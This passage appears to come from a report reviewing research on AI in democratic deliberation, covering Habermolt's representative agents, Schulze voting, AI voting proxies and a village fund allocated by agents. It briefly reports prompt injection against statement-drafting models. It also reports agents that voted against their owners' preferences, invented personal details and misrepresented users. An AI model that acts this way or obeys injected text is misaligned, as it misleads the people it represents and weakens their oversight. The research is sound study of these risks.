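AI can also improve a political conversation without trying to bring people's views together. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from October 2022 in which 1,574 Americans chatted online, each with a partner who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM. At every other turn, it offered three new versions of the message that person was about to send. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that their view was legitimate, and one was more polite. Writers could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. They accepted a suggestion two thirds of the time.

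People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to listen to political opponents and respect their right to argue their case. This second effect was about 6 points among the fewer than half of participants whose chats ran their full length. The assistant did not change participants' views on gun laws, and none of its benefits were detectable almost three months later.

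It is easier to show here than for the Habermas Machine that the citizen's judgement stays intact, because the assistant left the writer's position alone and the writer approved every message before it was sent. The partner may still misjudge the writer, since "I can see you care a lot about this issue" means less if the writer only clicked on it. But writers who used the assistant also became more willing to listen to opponents, so their politeness was probably at least partly sincere.

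### Accepting a decision one voted against

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. Before voting, about half spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions.

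After voting, about half of the participants explored a chart of the people interviewed. Each person appeared as a small figure, placed according to how strongly an LLM predicted they would support the proposal and how relevant their experience was. These participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read excerpts and hear a recording of the person's voice. All participants then saw a screen announcing a result that went against their vote.

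Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though this result was less certain. Their support for the policies did not change. People who saw the chart respected others' views more but were no keener to talk to those people.

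The chart raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had put more into the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, the tool works least well for the people who contribute most. The comparison group also saw very little besides the result, and one person who had neither the interview nor the chart called the process "some bull". A plain explanation of each side's arguments might therefore have raised trust almost as much as the recorded voices did.

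The researchers had fixed the results in advance, and they chose which figures appeared on the chart so that average support matched. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a practical way to put every participant on the losing side, but it also means the chart increased trust in results that no vote had produced. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, and stopped doubting after hearing their own recording among the profiles. A dishonest council could use the same display to make a false count believable. In interviews afterwards, participants asked to see who had voted and how, and wanted assurance that someone had vetted the process.

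## Habermolt: AI agents that deliberate for absent users

Inspired by the Habermas Machine, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, two researchers in Cape Town, built the public website Habermolt in 2026. Anyone can use it to create an AI agent that speaks for them in online discussions of political, social and ethical questions. The discussions don't decide anything. In *Habermolt*, published in May 2026, Low, Duys and three colleagues describe how the site works and how people used it. By then it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

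### From a chat to a winning statement

Suppose Joan, the Oakland tenant, creates an agent. It takes part in discussions like this:

1. Joan chats with the agent about what matters to her. It saves what it considers important in its memory, a free-text document that it uses in every discussion.
2. On a timer that Joan sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it thinks it knows her views well enough.
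3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf.
4. It reads the other agents' opinions. If it thinks an important position is missing, it proposes a statement for the whole group to adopt.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit Joan's values, and the site combines the agents' rankings to pick a winner.
6. Joan can later edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her agent proposed. The site then recalculates the result.

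Joan doesn't have to be there for steps 2 to 5, or even know about the discussion. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her on that topic first. People who already run their own agent with OpenClaw software can connect it to the site.

When Joan is absent, the agent has only the memory to rely on. The agent also shaped that memory by choosing what to ask her, what to write down and how to interpret her vaguer answers. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, illustrate the effect of the choice of question with a discussion on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent could save either answer as the parent's view and use it months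 later in a different discussion.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Habermolt uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does. The method compares statements in pairs. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, a paper since updated, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations that have adopted it. A statement that beats each of the others wins, but sometimes no statement beats them all. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about rents in Oakland: cap every rent (A), cap rents only in older buildings (B), or build public housing instead (C).

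| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six agents prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, so every statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins. A loses to C directly, but A beats B and B beats C, which makes a path from A to C. A path's strength is the smallest number of votes for any win along it, which here is the six for A over B. C's strongest path to A is its direct win, with only five votes, so A finishes ahead of C.

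A also finishes ahead of B, because six agents prefer A to B, while B's path back to A goes through C and has a strength of only five. A therefore wins, even though five of the nine agents prefer C to A. In effect, the method disregards that majority because it is the narrowest of the three.

Because agents join at different times, the site adds each new statement at the middle rank of existing rankings, where it stays until the agents next check in and can move it. Low and colleagues call this "an unbiased starting position", but it can determine the winner when there are few statements. If a fourth statement, D, were placed second in all nine rankings above, it would win before any of the nine agents had considered it, beating A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2.

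The pairwise comparisons protect against near-copies of a statement, but Low and Duys accept that someone could still pull the result their way by sending in several agents or pushing one towards a more extreme position.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured how much an agent's instructions can affect the outcome of a deliberation. They simulated thousands of discussions in which five agents, each representing an invented person, divided a budget among four priorities. In a version that used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 75% similar to what a person wanted when the group included their agent and 69% similar when it didn't, a difference of about six points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of five raised the similarity by more than three points, and so did moving it from the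 most to the least cooperative setting. On Habermolt, wordiness would matter less, because every agent submits one ranking however much it writes. But a user who knew which instructions worked would still have an advantage over one who just answered the interview honestly.

### Agents that sound alike

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether agents working from memory represent their users as well as agents that have just interviewed them on the topic. They had no direct measure of this, so they compared how varied the agents' opinions were. If agents write similar opinions for different people, they may be leaving out what distinguishes each person's view. The researchers turned the opinions into lists of numbers, as a RAG system does with passages, and calculated how similar the lists were within each discussion. A score of 1 would mean that the lists pointed in the same direction.

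| How the agent wrote the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| On the user's own system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory for one discussion began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a memory that Low and colleagues count as substantial, but the threshold for that was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

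Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and the similarity of its opinion to others was +0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found something comparable when seven models answered 100 open-ended questions as various invented people. A single sentence giving the person's occupation produced most of the gain in variety, and adding details such as age, race and location reduced variety in three of the models.

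Habermolt instructs its own agents to open with a clear claim, give the strongest reason next, and avoid "however" and anything else that sounds like hedging. These shared instructions may explain some of the similarity. But agents that users ran elsewhere could have different instructions, and their opinions were just as similar.

This makes it more likely that the models themselves are the cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research which found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and that models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's. When an agent's memory has nothing on a topic, the model may fill the gap with its usual answer. Habermolt instructs agents to admit when they have no clear position for their user, but a model can easily find a vague connection between "values fairness" and almost any policy.

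Agents can also become more alike by reading each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares groups of agents with the same agents working alone. The groups lost more diversity and ended up more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that held a stance finished on the same side. On Habermolt, this risk is greater when agents propose statements than when they write opinions, because the instructions for an opinion include the user's profile but not the other opinions.

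### Similar opinions can still be accurate

None of this shows that the agents misrepresented anyone. Habermolt's users chose to join, and many probably heard of it through AI research or its launch on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new technology products. These users may really agree about how to govern AI. Opinions about the same subject also tend to get similar numbers even when they disagree. For example, two agents could both start with "Technical safety governance is", and one could continue with "essential" and the other with "premature".

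Variety doesn't prove accuracy either, since an agent that made up its user's views at random would score very well on variety. The 33 opinions that followed an interview may have come from keener users or discussions on more divisive topics. The interviews probably added views that the memory lacked, but 33 opinions are too few to tell how much difference this made.

A better test is to ask people and their agents the same questions. Fell did this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) with 12 people in Britain, who helped build agents to represent them on household energy. They corrected the agents' descriptions of them, tried out the agents' answers and asked for changes. In a final survey, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell gave the agents the new scenarios that people had answered in that survey, some agents matched their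 person's answers on all of them and others on almost none.

The agents' answers were also much more alike than the people's. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. In a scenario about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. Nobody could have noticed this pattern by checking only one agent.

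Fell's study is small, but it shows why an agent's memory can't be a perfect record of a person's views. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for people struggling with their bills, and Fell updated the agent to match. In the survey, the agent followed that record and opposed such a tariff, but the participant was now neutral. People often have no settled view on an unfamiliar topic, so an answer the agent saves may differ from what the same person would say months later.

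### Statements people accept and statements they can use

Low and colleagues also tested the quality of the winning statements. For ten discussions, they compared Habermolt's winner with statements produced in nine other ways. Two small AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each agent's profile and opinion and judged whether a statement fitted them better than a plain AI summary of everyone's opinions did. They also rated how ready each statement was to act on, from 1 (a general principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows the results for three of the ten methods.

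| Method | Preferred to plain summary (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to plain summary (Anthropic judge) | Ready to act on (OpenAI / Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI summary | 50% (by definition) | 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| AI summary told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's winner | 62% | 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Habermolt's statements fitted the agents best but were vague. A score of 2 means a statement points to a kind of action without specifying who should take it or how to enforce it. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't score highest on both measures. This is plausible, because far more people have a reason to object to "Oakland should cap rent rises at 3% from January" than to "Oakland should protect tenants". Combining the same rankings with another method changed the scores very little, so the Schulze method doesn't seem to be the cause.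 The statements were vague even though the agents had instructions to rank vague ones low.

The size of the trade-off is much less certain, because the two judges' scores differed. In the OpenAI model's scores, making a summary specific greatly reduced its support. In the Anthropic model's scores, the specific summary did almost as well as Habermolt's winner. Low and colleagues average the two, which hides this difference. Neither judge was a user, so the scores measure how well a statement fits an AI-written profile and opinion. If the agent got Joan's views wrong, a statement could fit her profile perfectly and she might still reject it.

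As one remedy, Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. But the model would then be adding the 3% cap and the January deadline after the agents had finished ranking. The agents would at least need to vote again, and preferably the users would vote themselves.

### A right to correct that few people use

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 had the right to object and may have been content, but some may never have checked their agents' work. If all 91 users checked and eight found a mistake, agents misrepresented about 9% of users. If only 16 checked and half of them found a mistake, the rate could be about 50%. We can't tell from the number of revisions which is closer to the truth.

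People also had little reason to check their agents. A directory entry for *Habermolt* says the site looks like a meme site on purpose, and its example interview compares bananas with blueberries. Low and Duys write that nobody bothers to check their agent if the outcome won't change anything. They may be right that more people would check if a real decision were at stake, but people would then also have more reason to manipulate the result.

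To bring users back, the site has a model estimate each week which of an agent's recent actions is most likely to misrepresent its user, then emails the user about it. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but the model makes its estimate by comparing the action with the agent's memory. If the memory wrongly records that Joan opposes new building, the model will rate an opinion against new building as unlikely to misrepresent her.

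The few recorded complaints suggest what users might find if they checked what their agents wrote. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them after an email asking for a review. Some users wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to acknowledge a second position. The agents' instructions discourage such qualifications, so the site's designers may have caused some of the errors. Another user couldn't understand the opinion written on their behalf and asked for a simpler one. Three of the 12 exchanges ended without a correction. In one of these, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but still favoured world government.

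Correcting the memory doesn't repair past opinions either. If Joan's agent has misrepresented her on housing in ten discussions, she has to find and edit each opinion. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate items and recording which opinions each item influenced. Joan could then delete "opposes new building" and see every opinion that relied on it. They also propose asking users whether the agent got their view wrong or they have changed their minds, because only the first is the agent's mistake.

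Consent requires at least that people know what someone is saying for them, and a user's silence on Habermolt doesn't show that they do. Even approval would be fairly weak evidence, because many of Fell's participants were happy with agents that often disagreed with them. Fell suggests that people readily accept general descriptions as personal, as they do with vague psychic readings. A stricter check would show Joan two opinions, one written by her agent and one by another user's agent, and ask which is hers. Her approval would mean little if she couldn't tell.

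The site could also hold back each opinion until its user approves it. Users who didn't respond would then be treated as absent instead of as agreeing, but most discussions would probably be nearly empty. Low and Duys want to include people who would otherwise have no say, and an imperfect agent may be better than nothing for those people. But Low and Duys warn that if users never return to correct their agents, the agents will come to reflect the company that built the model. A council that counted such agents as citizens would mistake what was mostly one model's output for the views of many people.

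### Whether agents can change their users' minds

Deliberation is supposed to change people's views as well as combine them. Low and colleagues leave open whether it can change the views of people who are absent. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but the site offers no way to determine whether that statement, a newspaper article or the passing of time changed the user's mind.

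Anthis and colleagues provide the best evidence so far. They had 746 Americans divide budgets for AI policy, for example between limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes: joining a discussion with four AI agents, being interviewed by an agent that then took their place in the discussion, and being interviewed by a single AI model that wrote the policy without any discussion. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their choices changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 points when an agent took their place.

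The experiment had no group that simply divided the budget twice, so it can't show how much of the change came from taking part or sending an agent. The measure counts a change in any direction, so people who answer carelessly or can't remember their first answer also appear to have changed their minds. If answering twice accounted for 10 points, for instance, the effect would be 5.4 points for taking part and 3.9 for sending an agent. Sending an agent would then produce about seven tenths of the effect of taking part, rather than the nine tenths calculated from the raw figures. Participants' choices also changed after the process without a discussion, so the interview or the finished policy may have caused some of the change. The 1.5-point difference between taking part and sending an agent is more reliable, with taking part having the larger effect.

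The participants mostly felt that their agents had represented them accurately, but they preferred to speak for themselves. They rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Participants gave ratings while each process was under way, so they were paying more attention than a Habermolt user whose agent joins a discussion overnight.

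An agent can also change its user's mind without any deliberation. Some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and adopted it. One, who had opposed automatic control of household appliances, realised from the agent's answer that the real objection was to control by someone else. That participant reached a clearer view by thinking about it, but others may have accepted an answer simply because it sounded better. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked with AI assistants and found those that shared their opinions more trustworthy and persuasive. People may therefore be especially uncritical of an agent designed to represent their views.

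Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to four groups. The first would only be interviewed, the second would also see their agent's opinion, the third would see the full discussion as well, and the fourth would just answer the questions twice. Everyone would then explain their final view, which would help show whether they had weighed any new reasons or only copied the agent's conclusion.

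After each discussion, an agent could also show its user the best argument it had found against their view, and ask for a response before changing its memory. Joan would then do some of the deliberating herself. But Habermolt's agents have written about 15 opinions each, so at five minutes per discussion, responding would take her about an hour and a quarter. She would probably have to choose the few discussions she cares about most and keep her agent out of the rest.

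## The proposal for an AI proxy that votes

Habermolt's agents take part only in discussions that decide nothing. In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders consider letting such agents vote. An excerpt from the book, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), describes an AI proxy that learns a citizen's political views and helps her decide how to vote or, "far more speculatively", votes for her.

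The proxy would learn the citizen's views from their conversations and from her past votes, which she would have to tell it because ballots are secret. If these made her position on a new measure clear, it would not need to consult her. Otherwise it would ask her questions. It could also guess her answer and check the guess with her, which would show her how reliable it was. People who tolerate few mistakes could have it ask more often.

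Schneier and Sanders think that if proxies did most of the reading, ballots could have hundreds of items and votes could be held more often. Measures would no longer have to be yes-or-no questions, because a proxy could compare many versions of the same policy. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would form a legislature and debate and vote on bills, each consulting its owner on the issues that person cared about most.

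### Reasons for wanting one

In 2018, before today's chatbots, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part in politics more often and in more detail. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Hidalgo wanted every citizen to have their own agent, which differs from electing one AI politician to govern everyone, as a few places have tried to do. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" stood for election and won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

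One reason to want a proxy is that it could represent a voter's views more precisely than a party can. Parties offer bundles of policies, and a vote for a party shows little about which of them the voter likes. If Joan, the Oakland tenant, wants rent control, lower taxes and longer sentences for theft, she may find no party that offers all three. A proxy could vote for each separately. If a measure failed only because of its wording, the proxy could also support a revised version without Joan having to wait years for another election.

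Schneier and Sanders also hope for wider participation. Poorer and less motivated people vote less, and a proxy would lower the effort for everyone. People whose candidates always lose in their district would have a proxy representing them. But this assumes that everyone has an equally good proxy, and better models usually cost more.

Schneier and Sanders accept that a proxy could misunderstand its owner, favour the company that built it or get hacked. Their most basic worry is the "atrophy of our innate capability for democracy". People form their preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens would lose something by having proxies debate for them and report the result, even if the policies improved. They might also start to believe the AI's account of what they want. For now, Schneier and Sanders want AI to increase people's own engagement in politics.

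### How well models predict votes

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes an early test using choices that 267 Brazilians made around the 2022 presidential election. A website showed them pairs of proposals from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising state companies, and asked which they preferred. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as political leaning, age and education. The predictions were correct about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

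Most of the models' results were better than those of a rule that assumes people always prefer the proposals of their own side's candidate. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that rule is no help. But they were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants than for others, and some models often changed their prediction when the two proposals swapped places.

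The models were much more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. A random sample of 5% of participants explained only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding one model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total, which is good enough for a pollster but does not help a citizen whose vote the model got wrong.

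Newer models do better on an easier question. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two models the profiles of Americans who had voted for one of the two main candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model correctly named the chosen candidate for about 85% of voters. However, the profiles included each person's ideology, which reveals a lot about a choice between Biden and Trump but would probably reveal less about a vote on dialysis clinics or school bonds.

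The mistakes also didn't cancel out. In all three elections, Claude predicted too few Democratic votes among men (by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points) and too many among women (by 3.3 to 8.6 points). The predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Claude's error across all voters was never more than about 3 points, but in a two-party race a 3-point error changes the margin by 6 points, enough to reverse many elections.

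Qi and colleagues found no easy remedy for errors in predicting how different groups vote. When they told Claude to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 grew from 12 to 26 points, although this group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race worsened the predictions for racial groups on average, and Claude then put the Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low.

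A personal proxy should need fewer guesses of this kind, because it can ask its owner what she thinks. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that a class of 30 Stanford students tried this in 2026. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would be used as a test. They then discussed their values with personal agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agents' votes matched the students' own only 62% of the time on average.

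This is lower than the accuracy of the models that were given only a few facts about each Brazilian or American voter. The model's small size may partly explain the gap, but the students may also have had no firm views on shareholder proposals. Nobody checked how often they would have given the same answers a week later. If they would have changed two answers in ten, no agent could reliably have scored much above 80%.

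Two agents matched their owners on all ten proposals. If every agent had a 62% chance of being right on each vote, two or more of the 30 agents would get perfect scores only about 3% of the time, so some agents were probably better than others. One of the two students had asked her agent for the questions she would find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him. These seem like good ways to train an agent, but with only two cases, the methods may have had little to do with the scores.

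In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to judging a proxy by counting matches. On their definition, an agent represents someone well if putting it in that person's place leads to equally good outcomes for the participants, even if it doesn't copy the person's words. Jarrett and colleagues first presented the idea at a workshop in 2023. They trained models to write opinions and criticisms for members of small British groups that were looking for a shared statement, and concluded that such representatives are feasible.

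The definition makes sense in a group of five, where misrepresenting one member can change the statement. In a large election, almost any single proxy would satisfy it. One vote hardly ever changes the result, so even a proxy that voted at random would produce almost the same outcomes as its owner. If proxies replaced everyone, their mistakes could cancel out and the group would still satisfy the definition. But a citizen who authorises a proxy presumably wants her own vote to be right, not just the overall result.

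### Six wrong votes in 40

Suppose an AI proxy votes for Joan on 40 measures a year and chooses as she would 85% of the time. On average, it would cast six votes a year that she would reject. At the Stanford class's 62% accuracy, it would cast about 15.

If the proxy asks Joan about the ten measures it is least certain of, and is right 93% of the time on the other 30, it makes about two mistakes (30 × 0.07 = 2.1). Joan's answers prevent the other four mistakes it would have made, about two thirds of the total, because its own guesses on those ten measures would have been right only about 61% of the time.

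This works only if the proxy can identify the measures it is likely to get wrong. If it had picked the ten measures at random, the other 30 would still contain four or five mistakes. A simple way to measure a model's certainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. But when Qi and colleagues asked Claude five times about each voter, it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters, even though about 15% of its answers were wrong. Repetition would therefore have flagged very few of the mistakes. Other measures of certainty may work better, but designers would need to test them on real ballots before relying on them.

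Another benefit of asking selectively is that Joan would focus on the votes that are hardest to predict, which are often those where her values conflict. On rent control, for example, she wants both lower rents and more building. But she would still have to learn enough to answer well. If she answered all ten questions while waiting for a bus, she might give the proxy her preferences without exercising any judgement.

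The two remaining mistakes may also matter more to her than all the votes the proxy got right. The proxy could ask her about every measure she cares about as well as those it is unsure of, but she would have to answer more questions. Either way, she won't know which votes were wrong unless she checks all 30 herself.

### What a perfect predictor would replace

Better models could reduce these mistakes, but some critics would object even to a proxy that made none. Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for AI in democracy: it should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equal participation, and augment active citizenship without substituting for it. A voting proxy might make participation more equal if it brought in people who rarely vote. It conflicts most clearly with the last principle, since voting is part of active citizenship.

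Their reason is that people benefit from deliberation, for example by changing their minds, only if they take part. Even if an AI proxy predicted a person's vote perfectly, that person would have formed no new view, heard no objection and given no one a reason. They follow the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali in wanting to keep LLMs away from formal decisions. Lazar and Manuali would still let LLMs help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

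It is also unclear whether a perfect proxy should predict a voter's present opinion or the one she would reach after more thought. Suppose Joan favours rent control today, but would turn against it if she spent an evening discussing it with her brother. A proxy that predicts her considered opinion would vote against rent control, even though Joan, who has not had the discussion, still supports it. The proxy might be right about what she would have concluded, but she would have no reason of her own to accept its vote unless she did the thinking it was supposed to spare her.

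A proxy also depends on its owner continuing to think about political questions, because it learns her views from what she says and does. If she stops, it has only old answers to learn from. A reader of Free Systems asked what would happen when people's values changed. The author replied that it would be hard enough to get people to train their agents once, and perhaps harder to get them to do it again.

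Defenders of proxies can reply that this objection compares proxies with an ideal citizen. Most people skip a ballot measure, follow a party or pick an option almost at random rather than spend an evening discussing it, and they leave nearly all laws to politicians. Schneier and Sanders write in AI Frontiers that everyone in a complex society is used to "ceding the most important decisions governing their lives to a faceless machine".

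This reply is largely right about measures that a citizen would have ignored, because a proxy replaces very little judgement there. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) offers some support for it. The paper describes a study of more than 50,000 AI voting personas, based on profiles of real voters, in 363 scenarios. These were national elections and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. AI representation worked better for people who abstained than for voters in general. It could also let projects win that would otherwise have lost because of abstentions, especially when the votes were counted with methods designed to be fairer than simple majority rule.

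An earlier paper on this research, *Generative AI voting* (2024), found that people who had participated more actively seemed "irreplaceable", because the models could not estimate their choices accurately. Proxies may therefore work better for people who would not have voted than for those who would have thought about their choice. The paper recommends using AI representation only for a limited time, to bring abstainers back until nobody needs it.

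But some people abstain on purpose, and *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* accepts that they may have good reasons and that abstaining can send a powerful message. If a resident stays away because she thinks the council has already decided, that message would be lost if an AI voted for her. Someone who skips a measure she doesn't understand leaves the decision to others, some of whom may understand it. A proxy would make the electorate more representative of the population, but it would not make the electorate's decisions better considered.

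It would also be hard to limit a proxy to measures its owner would have ignored. Once the proxy can fill in the whole ballot, Joan may not open it, and so miss the two or three measures she would have discussed with her brother. The low level of deliberation today is a good reason to accept help with most of the ballot, but a weaker reason to give up the deliberation that does take place.

### Politicians, delegates and proxies

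Citizens already delegate most decisions to politicians, but on different terms. The table compares a legislator elected in a district with an AI proxy that votes in secret ballots.

| | Elected politician | AI proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it authority | The voters of a district, for a fixed term | One citizen, who can withdraw it at any time |
| What it is supposed to follow | Its own judgement, its party and its voters | That citizen's views |
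| Who can see its votes | Everyone | Only the citizen |
| Who questions its reasons | Opponents, journalists and voters | Only the citizen, if anyone |
| What a bad vote can cost it | Its seat | Nothing, though its maker may lose a customer |

The proxy has a stronger claim to act on Joan's behalf than the politician who represents her. She may have voted against that politician, and she can't dismiss them until the next election, but she would choose her own proxy and could switch it off at any time.

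A politician is easier to hold to account than an AI proxy. A legislator who votes for an unpopular law has to defend it in public, and citizens who never read the law benefit from the scrutiny of those who did. Nobody else can scrutinize Joan's proxy without seeing how it cast her vote. Joan might not check it either, since few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents. Auditors could test the underlying model with invented voters, but they couldn't tell Joan whether it had represented her views accurately.

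Politicians are also supposed to do more than repeat their voters' opinions. Free Systems quotes Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". A proxy faces the same problem when its owner has no view, because it has to interpret the owner's values without quietly substituting the model's. Voters can ask a politician why she departed from their opinion and hold her to her answer later, but a proxy's explanation may not describe what led to its vote.

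The Stanford students saw some of these problems when they put their agents in a mock legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes on three divisive proposals, and the students could not step in. One agent voted against all its owner's preferences without giving a clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. Many agents spent tokens on votes they would have received anyway. This was a classroom game with worthless tokens, but it shows that a proxy in Schneier and Sanders's legislature would need information on how strongly its owner felt and what she would trade away, as well as how she would vote.

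An intermediate option is liquid democracy, in which citizens either vote themselves or pass their vote to a person they trust, who can pass it on again. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would be a good delegate. This evidence applies only indirectly to AI proxies, which are meant to copy their owner's view, not supply a wiser one. But owners would still have to judge whether a proxy was good, perhaps with less information than they would have about a person, whose neighbours they could ask and whose career they could look up.

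The two systems could also merge. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on using AI to pass votes to people with similar views. A reader of Free Systems suggested that people might tell their agents to copy the votes of someone else's agent. A celebrity with a popular agent could then control a large block of votes without standing for office. The company behind a widely used model might have similar influence even if nobody chose it as a delegate, because every proxy built on that model could share its political leaning.

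Outsiders might gain such influence too. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that changes how a model behaves. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on models that draft group statements from British people's opinions, and found that attacks that sounded rational or procedural worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. If proxies read the campaigns' arguments about a measure, one well-written paragraph might sway thousands of them. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a government could use the personal data behind the proxies to monitor citizens, and that people who trust their proxies may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. After several years of work on augmented democracy, Gudiño-Rosero does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI.

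### A village fund that agents allocated

Personal agents have already made decisions about real money. In June 2026, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, gave its residents AI agents for a month. The organisers, Edge Esmeralda (2026), expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 at any time. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes the results.

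Residents used their agents to create 82 AI personas called Sims, each with its own written values. The Sims ran on Simocracy, a system that records agents' decisions in a public ledger and is led by the technology company Protocol Labs. They evaluated 35 proposals for spending a $10,000 community fund, in ten rounds of $1,000. In each round, every participating Sim estimated how much good each proposal would do with different amounts of money, and a program combined these estimates into an allocation. The money went to projects such as a sauna, a study of trauma imaging and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

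The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it went into the ledger, so the agents' decisions counted without further human action. However, the Sims submitted estimates and did not cast ballots, and at most about one in six of the expected visitors had a Sim.

Cosmos Institute gives no overall rate of agreement between the Sims and their owners, so it is largely unknown how faithful the Sims were. One owner said that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another liked theirs but corrected one of its votes. Some of the village's agents invented personal details or attributed made-up ideas to their owners. That is a bad sign for a representative, although these reports concern the agents in general.

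The organisers concluded that agents could legitimately represent people only with much more in place, including rules on identity and on whose agent gets a seat, and ways to correct, withdraw or appeal against a decision. Owners would also have to approve what agents decide in their name. Ten approvals in a month would have been easy, but approving hundreds of ballot items would take up much of the time a proxy is meant to save. The organisers also worried that people could be better represented but read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments.

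### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in 2026. It asked how they would most like their community to make decisions. Nearly half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf. The respondents do not represent the world's population. CIP recruited them through an online platform, and 67% were under 35. They were probably more comfortable with AI than most people, which makes the low support for an AI that decides more striking.

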